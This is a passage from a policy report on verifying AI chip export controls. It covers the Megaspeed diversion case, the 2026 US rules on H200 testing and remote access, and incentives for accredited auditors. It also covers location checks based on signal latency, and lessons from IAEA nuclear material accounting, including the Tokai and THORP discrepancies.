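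Each of these records has its own blind spot:

- **Sales records** show who paid, which may reveal little about where the goods went. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore in the year to January 2025, or 18% of its revenue, while shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*.
- **Customs data** depend on what the importer declared, and commercial databases can miss shipments. They also lose track of goods that leave the country under a false description.
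- **A count on site** covers only the places the inspector visits, on the day of the visit. If the visits are weeks apart, the holder can truck the same servers from one site to the next and have them counted twice, unless the inspector compares serial numbers.

A site's power capacity gives a rough estimate of how many chips it can run. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the unit ended its contract with Megaspeed in 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another tenant. At about one kilowatt per chip, that could run 68,000 H100s, or fewer Blackwell chips, which draw more power. Megaspeed's largest site could therefore have powered at most about half of the 136,000 imported chips. The rest would have needed other data centres or a lot of storage, and an inspector could ask Megaspeed for the addresses. The end of the contract also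 made the earlier visits less useful, because it is not publicly known where the servers Nvidia saw there went.

In early 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks that seemed to be still in their packaging, but no AI chips. This account comes from one unnamed official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Yet import records list Nvidia hardware, including H100s, for the same subsidiary between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

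The official believes that most of Megaspeed's hardware went to Indonesia and that much of it continued to China, possibly by private jet. This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's account of servers going to Malaysia and with the quantities that Nvidia saw there. The subsidiary also rented space in an industrial estate outside Jakarta, and the report does not make clear which premises the police searched, so empty racks at one address do not show where the chips were.

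### Shipped to China, or used from China

Coverage of Megaspeed often pairs the suspicion that the company sent chips to China, which would have required a US licence, with the suspicion that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese companies used them over the internet.

The most concrete evidence on shipment comes from Shanghai. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) recounts Bloomberg's finding that two Chinese firms had listed Blackwell hardware in loan documents. One had pledged a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a $14 million loan. The data centres involved have links to Alice Huang. Bloomberg used the rack's serial number and a public warranty database to trace it to Gigabyte, but says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware. A Gigabyte subsidiary supplied Megaspeed's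 Indonesian arm, though it presumably has many other customers. Gigabyte's record of who bought the rack would probably show whether it is connected to Megaspeed.

Larger claims have less public support. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Megaspeed and Speedmatrix moved at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, according to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*. The customs count up to November 2025 comes to $4.6 billion, and the later shipments in the New York Times report would add at most about $800 million. Even if all of these chips had gone to China, the total would be about $5.4 billion. The $7.5 billion figure could be right only if the customs count missed some imports or the price per chip was higher.

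A location check can test the first suspicion. If a chip returns a signed reply to a server in Malaysia within a few milliseconds, it is not in Shanghai. The method works only if the chip is switched on, so it would not have helped with the boxes that officials saw in September 2024. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would begin requiring buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies the location of their AI servers.

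The same check cannot test the second suspicion, because the software would correctly report that the chips were in Malaysia whether the customer was a local university or Alibaba. To find out who uses the chips, an inspector needs rental contracts, payment records and logs of who ran which jobs.

Some of that evidence is already public in Megaspeed's case. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Corporate records cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* show that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex as security under a June 2024 agreement. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted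 chips. A customer that prepays for capacity in Southeast Asia would normally want the chips running there, so the contracts are weak evidence that most of the hardware did not go to China.

Renting chips outside China to Chinese companies was generally lawful at the time. Megaspeed's ownership mattered because the company could have broken US rules if it had bought the chips on behalf of a Chinese company instead of for its own rental business. BIS closed much of the rental gap only in November 2026, with its remote-access rule.

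### From first suspicion to blacklisting

Twenty-six months passed between the first reported visit and the first US trade restriction on Megaspeed.

| Date | Check or measure | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | US officials visit Speedmatrix in Malaysia | Some chips in boxes, no conclusive evidence | 聯合新聞網 |
| May 2025 | Commerce requests Nvidia's sales records | None | Hindustan Times |
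| 24 June 2025 | BIS checks Megaspeed in Singapore | None about the chips | Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs |
| Several times in 2025 | Nvidia makes spot checks | Many servers seen at the largest site | Free Malaysia Today |
| Early 2026 | Indonesian police search the local subsidiary | Unused racks, no AI chips | The Straits Times |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed and six related firms | Suppliers need a licence, likely to be denied | CNA |

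The investigation appears to have stalled in the second half of 2025. In August Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the BIS investigators and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had authorised him to do so. The investigators declined to meet him. Business Today reports that BIS staff had to route requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval before contacting the company. Late in the year the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* says this sequence does not establish that Nvidia's approach caused the transfer.

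Critics focus on the Entity List, the blacklist that Commerce controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on it for months, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Two days later Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, MeriTalk reports.

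The departments replied in their joint statement that Commerce had started the investigation itself, and promised to prosecute any crime they found. They also pointed to 17 defendants charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations. RedState, a conservative website, noted that the statement did not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the list. Commerce added the company six days later.

A listing requires only a government judgement that a company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, not proof of diversion. Commerce made that judgement in November 2026, while the criminal case was still open. A criminal investigation can be a good reason to delay a public listing, which warns the suspect, but Megaspeed had known of the US interest since at least June 2025, when BIS officials visited its premises. If Commerce had made the listing after that visit, the more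 than $800 million worth of hardware that reached Speedmatrix from October onwards would have needed a licence.

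## Third-party checks in US chip export rules

Two US export rules from 2026 rely on private parties to check what BIS cannot easily check itself. Since January, a private laboratory has had to test AI chips before an exporter can ship them to China. Since November, exporters have had to find out who rents computing power from the overseas data centres they supply. Neither rule requires an independent inspector to visit the building where the chips run. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US research institute, has proposed using private auditors who could make such visits.

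### The H200 rule: a laboratory test before export

The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 (the H100's processor with more memory) and of comparable or weaker chips. BIS used to presume that it would refuse a licence for these exports. It now judges each application on its merits, provided the exporter makes several certifications.

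To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, is the chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

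Before each shipment leaves the United States, the laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and external connection speed are no higher than the exporter stated in its application. The laboratory may test a representative sample, which it chooses itself so that the exporter cannot hand over a few prepared chips. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale. It may not benefit from the export beyond its fee.

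This test guards against an exporter who ships chips more powerful than the licence allows. The rule sets no minimum sample size. A small sample is enough if the whole batch is too powerful, but if only 1% of the chips are too powerful, a sample of 30 would include one of them about 26% of the time.

The laboratory's work ends before the chips leave the country. The rule does not require it to record serial numbers or seal the boxes, so its certificate would not help an inspector in Shanghai establish that the chips in a rack are the ones it tested. The certificate also does not show where the chips go afterwards or what the buyer does with them. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the testing as a check of "performance and security", but all the specifications the rule lists for the laboratory concern performance.

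The rule also caps the total TPP exported to China and Macau at half the total TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States since its launch. If US users had received 600,000 H200s, the cap would be 300,000. Checking this requires knowing how many chips went to US users, which is difficult when the manufacturer sells through server makers. Nvidia apparently missed 50,000 chips when it counted the purchases of one customer, Megaspeed.

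The exporter collects the remaining assurances on paper. It must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. It must also verify that the buyer will not give undisclosed users the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on the chips without BIS's permission. BIS commits to routinely confirming relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but not to making site visits.

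An inspector could compare the security measures and the list of remote users with what is on site. The promise about military use is much harder to test, because a civilian company can train a model on the chips and later give a copy to an army without any visible change to the chips.

The US government, which decides whether to license these exports, also profits from them. President Trump agreed to allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee for the government, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. The laboratory that tests the chips may not profit from an export beyond its testing fee.

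### The remote-access rule

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware. It gave that opinion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. In a November 2026 letter to Commerce, Senator Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models this way, according to MeriTalk.

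The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule released on 16 November, took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so the rule treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group as Chinese.

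TPP adds up across chips, so about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each, reach the threshold of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing the technology news site TechCrunch. At about a kilowatt each, these chips need less than one megawatt, and Megaspeed's largest site had power for about ninety times as many. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up data centres that share resources and workloads. But the threshold is based on capacity, not duration, so a Chinese customer may rent 700 H100s all year without triggering it.

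Licensing obligations continue after chips are delivered. If a data centre starts to serve covered companies above the threshold, the operator or whoever else makes the change needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already provided such access must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That puts the deadline at 17 February 2027.

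The duty to identify end users works mainly through what the supplier knows. Suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing answer more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before it ships. Either way, a data centre that does not answer risks losing its supply of chips. That risk gives BIS no influence over a data centre that already has all the chips it wants, though BIS can still threaten penalties.

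The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

### What an auditor could check in the records

According to the National Law Review, the monthly reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An outside auditor could compare these entries with invoices and customs data, and look up the parent companies in corporate registers. The required fields do not include serial numbers, so an auditor on a visit could check the number of chips but would need the seller's records to confirm that they were the ones reported.

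For data centres that serve foreign customers, the harder task is to find customers the operator has misclassified. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in its own name and 300 more through a reseller in Singapore. The operator's records show the company renting 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, but it actually rents 800, or about 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold. An auditor who checks only the customers marked as Chinese will miss the 300 chips rented through the reseller.

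To find the other 300 chips, the auditor has to start from the full customer list and follow contracts and payments to the company that uses the capacity. Holland & Knight reads the rule as covering such indirect access too, for example when a customer from another country trains a model for a Chinese company. The auditor should also compare total rentals with the hardware on site. If 4,000 chips are running and the contracts account for 3,200, the operator has to explain the remaining 800.

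Records from outside the company make such comparisons more useful. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An auditor with access to those disclosures could compare them with what an operator told its American supplier.

The rule exempts computing that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. Auditing this exemption would be difficult because a customer could describe any job as product ranking in a contract. An auditor would need a way to monitor the work itself to tell whether the chips were training a general-purpose model.

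### Private auditors with BIS accreditation

BIS is poorly equipped to carry out many such audits itself. As of July 2026, its budget is relatively small and its technology is outdated, according to Avellar, writing for IAPS. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but that sum would have to cover controls on all products with both civilian and military uses, and Avellar does not expect it to make up the shortfall. By comparison, a single buyer in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in two years.

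The workload is also growing. BIS estimated that the H200 rule would add 100 licence applications a year, and the November rule adds licences for five countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

IAPS therefore suggests that BIS accredit private auditors. Avellar outlines the idea and refers to a fuller version by Aarne and Grunewald, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. An accredited auditor could check where chips are, who controls the company that holds them, and whether their declared use fits that company's business. The last check is the weakest because a company's line of business is only indirect evidence of what its chips compute.

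The H200 rule offers one possible way to appoint and pay third-party auditors. The exporter chooses the laboratory, tells BIS which one it chose, and forwards the laboratory's certificate. BIS may revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they choose another. The rule sets no specific fine for a laboratory that certifies falsely, although general laws against false statements may apply.

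The same arrangement would be riskier with auditors who visit buyers. A second laboratory can repeat a measurement of a chip's speed, but a site audit involves more judgement, for instance about whether boxed servers are really waiting for a delayed data centre. The servers may also have moved by the time anyone repeats the audit.

A small calculation shows when an auditor would be tempted to keep quiet about a violation. Let F be the income it expects from the client in future years, V the value of its accreditation, and q the chance that BIS discovers its silence and withdraws the accreditation. Silence pays if

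F > q × V

Suppose the client is worth $5 million to the auditor, and the accreditation, which gives the auditor access to all its clients, is worth $50 million. If q is 5%, staying silent costs the auditor $2.5 million on average, less than the $5 million it would lose by reporting. If BIS rechecked enough sites to raise q to 20%, staying silent would cost $10 million on average, more than reporting.

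But if an auditor has only one client, its accreditation is worth no more than that client's business, so V equals F and the auditor profits from staying silent for any q below 100%. Chip auditors could easily end up in this position, because a few companies sell most AI chips and a few own most of them. The H200 rule's ban on financial stakes would not help, since an auditor can depend on a client's fees without owning any of its shares.

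The best remedy would probably be for BIS to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on all exporters. The auditor would then lose nothing by reporting a violation, and an exporter could not look for a more lenient firm. If exporters still chose their own auditors, BIS could limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client and recheck a random sample of its audits.

Legal liability would also discourage auditors from staying silent. But an auditor liable for every diversion it missed would charge very high fees or avoid risky buyers, who most need auditing. Holding auditors liable for skipping tests they had agreed to perform would be more workable. An auditor who accepted photographs instead of visiting the warehouse, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, would then be liable.

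Avellar suggests that export controls could be used to test methods for a future international agreement. The agreement could reuse those methods, but it would need a different way to appoint auditors. BIS may be a neutral employer of auditors in a dispute between Nvidia and its customers, but China would have little reason to treat an auditor chosen by the US government as a third party.

### Visits, video and response times

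Auditors could check a chip's location in person, by video or by measuring how quickly the chip responds to a message. The table follows Avellar's comparison and adds some weaknesses from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High, mostly staff time | Everything the inspector can reach that day, including boxed chips | Staged hardware, or hardware moved between visits |
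| Video directed by the auditor | Lower than a visit | What the camera shows, including boxed chips | Staging or an artificial video feed |
| Response-time check | Relatively low | Chips that are switched on and connected, almost continuously | No view of chips in transit or storage |

Avellar recommends checking response times first, then using a video call or a visit when something looks wrong. That saves money on chips in normal operation, but chips in storage would still need a call or visit.

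Directed video is better than the photographs and videos in that case because the auditor decides what the camera shows. The auditor could pick a server at random, then have staff switch it on and get one of its chips to sign a number the auditor has just made up. A video recorded earlier could not contain the right signature. But the holder could still show a replica on camera while a genuine chip in another building produced the signature.

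The response-time check rests on a simple bound. If a message and its answer together take a time t, and signals travel at speed v, the distance d between the server that asks and the chip can be at most

d ≤ v × t / 2

If signals travel through optical fibre at 200,000 km a second and the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If signing took 4 milliseconds, only 6 would remain for travel and the limit would fall to 600 km. An inspector may subtract the 4 milliseconds only if the holder cannot make the chip sign faster.

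The bound assumes the signal travels through ordinary fibre for the whole distance. Radio signals move through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a holder with a chain of microwave links could answer from up to 1,500 km away in the same time. A cautious inspector would use the higher speed to calculate the bound. The inspector also has to know where the asking server is, trust its clock, and send a message the holder could not predict. The chip's secret key must also still be inside the chip.

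Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. Sanya, at the southern end of China's Hainan island, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even if the signal travels at the higher speed, though it could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about a millisecond to show that it is not in China, which leaves little time for signing.

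A late response is weak evidence of diversion, since network congestion can cause it as well as distance. But if a chip has responded quickly for months and then starts responding slowly or stops responding, the auditor has good reason to ask for a video call the same day.

### Bills that would require tracking

In mid-November 2026, mandatory tracking of AI chips was still a proposal. Global News reports that Senate bills would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips to prevent them from being diverted to unauthorised regions. Another bill, which would extend export controls to remote access, had passed the House of Representatives but had not become law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

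BIS had supported the remote-access bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and then issued its November rule without that authority. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. If a court decided it does not, suppliers might no longer have to collect some of the customer records that an auditor would want.

Nvidia's plan to require buyers outside the United States to use location software could give regulators some of the same information without a law. But Nvidia can change its sales conditions, and it would be checking its own customers.

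Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the remote-access rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take measures to protect its interests, according to Global News. China could make the same complaint about compulsory location checks on chips in third countries. The complaint has some merit, since the United States wrote these rules alone and judges whether others comply with them.

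## Nuclear material accounting by the IAEA

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation whose inspectors check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. It first inspected a nuclear site in 1962 and has described its role as that of an "objective international auditor". Its inspectors work under agreements that the inspected states have signed, so those states cannot easily object to inspections as China objected to the US remote-access rule. Some of the IAEA's methods would work better on chips than on plutonium because inspectors can count chips exactly, although measuring what chips have computed is harder than weighing plutonium.

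### The aim of safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The model text for their agreements with the IAEA, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets two aims: the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection.

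Diversion includes the removal of material for "purposes unknown". An article in the IAEA *Bulletin* explains that inspectors therefore need not find out what a state did with missing material, or prove that it went into a bomb. An AI agreement could use the same wording. A holder who could not account for 500 chips would then be in breach even if nobody learned what they had computed.

The agency had to define "significant" and "timely" numerically. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to convert each material into metal bomb parts if it had already built the necessary plants and tested everything else.

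| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and similar compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals roughly follow these times: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside spent fuel, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. A well-prepared state could still turn plutonium metal into bomb parts between two monthly inspections, since this takes 7–10 days.

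Critics also dispute the IAEA's figures for how much material a bomb requires. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives lower estimates for plutonium than the IAEA's 8 kg, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg. If the right figure were 4 kg, every undetected loss in the calculations below would be enough for twice as many bombs.

The United States and China accept much less inspection than most states. They are two of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These states give the IAEA lists of eligible facilities, and the agency selects some to inspect. Its 2024 conclusions for the five states covered only the selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An agreement that covered all large data centres would require both countries to accept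 more inspection than they do from the IAEA.

### From declaration to inspection

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into material balance areas. In each area, the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and take stock of what is inside. In a data centre, a hall with controlled doors could serve the same purpose.

For each area, the operator keeps a ledger of every batch of material, backed by shipping papers, weighing records and laboratory results. The operator calculates the book inventory, the amount that should be present, by starting with the amount found at the last stocktaking, adding what has come in since and subtracting what has gone out. The operator reports these figures to a national authority, which passes them to the IAEA. Periodically, often once a year, the operator takes stock again to find how much is actually there.

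IAEA inspectors compare the ledger with the supporting papers and the state's reports. Around the time of the stocktaking, they also check a random sample of the items on the operator's list, using a sampling formula much like the one for chips. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation from outside and send small samples to a laboratory. A quick radiation reading can reveal an empty container, but detecting the removal of 2% of the contents requires a precise measurement.

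The IAEA also matches each shipment that one site reports with the receipt that another reports, and sends states the results twice a year. The same matching for chips could have exposed the 50,000 chips that Nvidia apparently missed in Megaspeed's purchases, if Nvidia's hardware partners had reported their sales.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Measuring plutonium takes time and money, so inspectors try not to measure the same container twice. After verifying a container, they seal it or point a camera at it. If the seal is intact or the recording has no gaps when they return, they can rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

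The simpler type of seal closes a loop of metal wire or optical fibre and carries a unique number and markings, which inspectors check on their return. The other type contains a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop and logs every opening. Someone could leave the seal intact and cut through the bottom of the container, so inspectors have to examine the container and the loop too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites IAEA totals of more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors.

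Staff may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft. Inspectors resolve the doubt by measuring the contents again. They can also seal unmeasured material to keep it in place until they have time to measure it.

### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, the operator subtracts the measured stock from the book inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

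MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 480 kg at the end. There should be 500 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. Someone may have stolen 20 kg, but the plutonium may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may have been slightly wrong.

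Material unaccounted for (MUF) can also be negative. In 2005, Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant had 0.6 kg more plutonium than its books predicted, according to *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* by CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group. Reprocessing does not create plutonium, so a surplus must come from an error in the accounts.

The IAEA tests whether measurement error could explain the MUF. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA gives 1% as the measurement uncertainty that operators can achieve under normal conditions. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year, the standard deviation of its MUF is

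σ = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

Even if nobody steals anything, MUF will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year in three.

An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm sets the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would then trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

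(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. If someone takes one significant quantity (8 kg), the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to about 6%.

An alarm set at 8 kg would go off in about 46% of years in which nothing was stolen. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the original error rates, the plant would have to reduce its measurement uncertainty to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the material it handles.

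A thief can exploit this uncertainty without falsifying anything, because the missing plutonium becomes part of the MUF. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". To make the MUF look smaller, the thief can exaggerate the amount of plutonium lost in waste, which inspectors may find hard to check. The thief can also take plutonium from a container and leave the old weight in the books. The MUF then looks normal, but an inspector who measures that container can find the shortage.

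### What the IAEA adds to the balance

One remedy is to close the accounts more often. If the plant in the example closed its accounts monthly, each balance would cover about 667 kg. With the same 1% uncertainty, the standard deviation would be 6.7 kg, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 22 kg, which is just under three significant quantities. But this calculation assumes that the operator can measure plutonium inside running equipment as accurately as plutonium in containers. Where measurement is impossible, the IAEA accepts a documented estimate.

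Monthly accounts are much better at detecting a sudden theft than a slow one. A thief who takes 0.67 kg a month will have 8 kg after a year, yet the theft raises each month's chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. Twelve tests a year also produce at least one false alarm in about 46% of years without theft. Inspectors can add up the monthly results to look for a trend, but the error from a miscalibrated scale used every month also adds up.

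Inspectors also measure samples themselves, so they don't have to trust the operator's instruments. They compare the plant with its declared design, which can reveal an undeclared pipe or exit. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors cover the routes by which plutonium could leave. A detector at a doorway can pick up plutonium that should not be there, regardless of how accurate the plant's scales are.

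These measures make theft harder, but they cannot fully replace an accurate balance. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, inspectors have to measure the material again, with the same uncertainty as before. At a large plant with plutonium in many tanks and pipes, that uncertainty could leave them unable to tell whether dozens of kilograms are missing.

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* discusses a 1990 critique in which the MIT physicist Marvin Miller attributed the weaknesses of safeguards at nuclear fuel plants to technical and political obstacles. The paper warns the IAEA against streamlining inspections at the expense of better accounting at declared sites. This warning is reasonable, because cameras and seals are most useful if inspectors can use accounting to resolve the alarms they raise.

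### Discrepancies at Tokai and THORP

In January 2003 Japan's government reported that the Tokai plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977, a shortfall of more than 25 significant quantities. In that time the plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), so the shortfall was about 3% of its output.

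The 206 kg was not MUF in the strict sense, because it arose before the plant's own accounts began. Power stations had used computer models to estimate the plutonium in their spent fuel, and Tokai measured it only after dissolving the fuel. The science ministry's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (MEXT, 2003) lists the causes: the models were inaccurate, some plutonium had decayed in storage, and the plant had underestimated how much stuck to the discarded metal tubes that had held the fuel.

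The IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the plant's liquid waste tanks, and the IAEA later confirmed that the plant had measured this waste inadequately, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. In April 2003, the Japanese government reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted plutonium.

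A separate fuel factory at Tokai had 70 kg of plutonium unaccounted for in 1994 (The Independent, *Japan's missing plutonium*, 1994). Officials said it had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium (Nuclear Monitor, *PU no longer unaccounted for?*, 1994). This explanation was plausible, but inspectors could confirm it only by measuring dust in a working production line.

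At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked 83,000 litres of liquid containing 160 kg of plutonium and 22 tonnes of uranium onto the floor of a shielded cell. The operator learned of the leak in April 2005, at least eight months after it began, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* explains that accounting revealed the leak through a gap between the amounts of material entering and leaving the plant. The pipe probably broke from metal fatigue because a suspended tank swayed whenever the plant stirred its contents, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*.

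The plutonium at THORP never left the building, but a thief who had taken 160 kg would have had eight months to use it. An annual balance with the 80 kg standard deviation from the example would have had only about a 64% chance of detecting a loss that large.

### Chips as countable items

The IAEA distinguishes bulk material, such as powders and liquids, from items, such as fuel assemblies. A fuel assembly is a bundle of fuel rods that normally stays in one piece from the factory to the storage pool. For items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. If the records list 200 assemblies and inspectors count 199, measurement error cannot explain the difference, so either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing.

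Chips are items too, so inspectors can count them instead of measuring them in bulk. If a data centre should have 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,990, ten are missing. A 1% measurement error would have hidden a shortage of that size. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines an agreement that uses this advantage. States would give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and report its specifications and location to an international organisation. They could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time.

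A count can still include fakes, like the replicas in the Super Micro case. A state can replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. To catch borrowed servers, inspectors can check identifiers at all of a holder's sites on the same day.

Nuclear fuel is easier to authenticate than AI chips in one respect, because it emits radiation whether or not anyone cooperates, while a chip that is switched off gives an inspector little to measure. One IAEA instrument uses the gamma rays from a spent fuel assembly to detect the removal of a single rod.

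Wasil and colleagues call the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspections of hardware. But a spent fuel assembly can stay under seal for years, while technicians must open servers to replace failed parts. An inspector would have to attend each repair of a sealed server or check its chips again afterwards. For chips in use, frequent electronic identity checks would probably be more practical than seals. Seals would be most useful for boxed chips and spares, which cannot be checked electronically.

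An operator could exaggerate how many chips it loses to breakage, just as a plutonium plant can exaggerate its waste. If an operator with 100,000 chips writes off 2% a year as broken, 2,000 chips leave the inventory annually, and some may still work. To guard against this, an inspector can check the identifiers of the discarded chips and watch their destruction.

### The chip-hour balance

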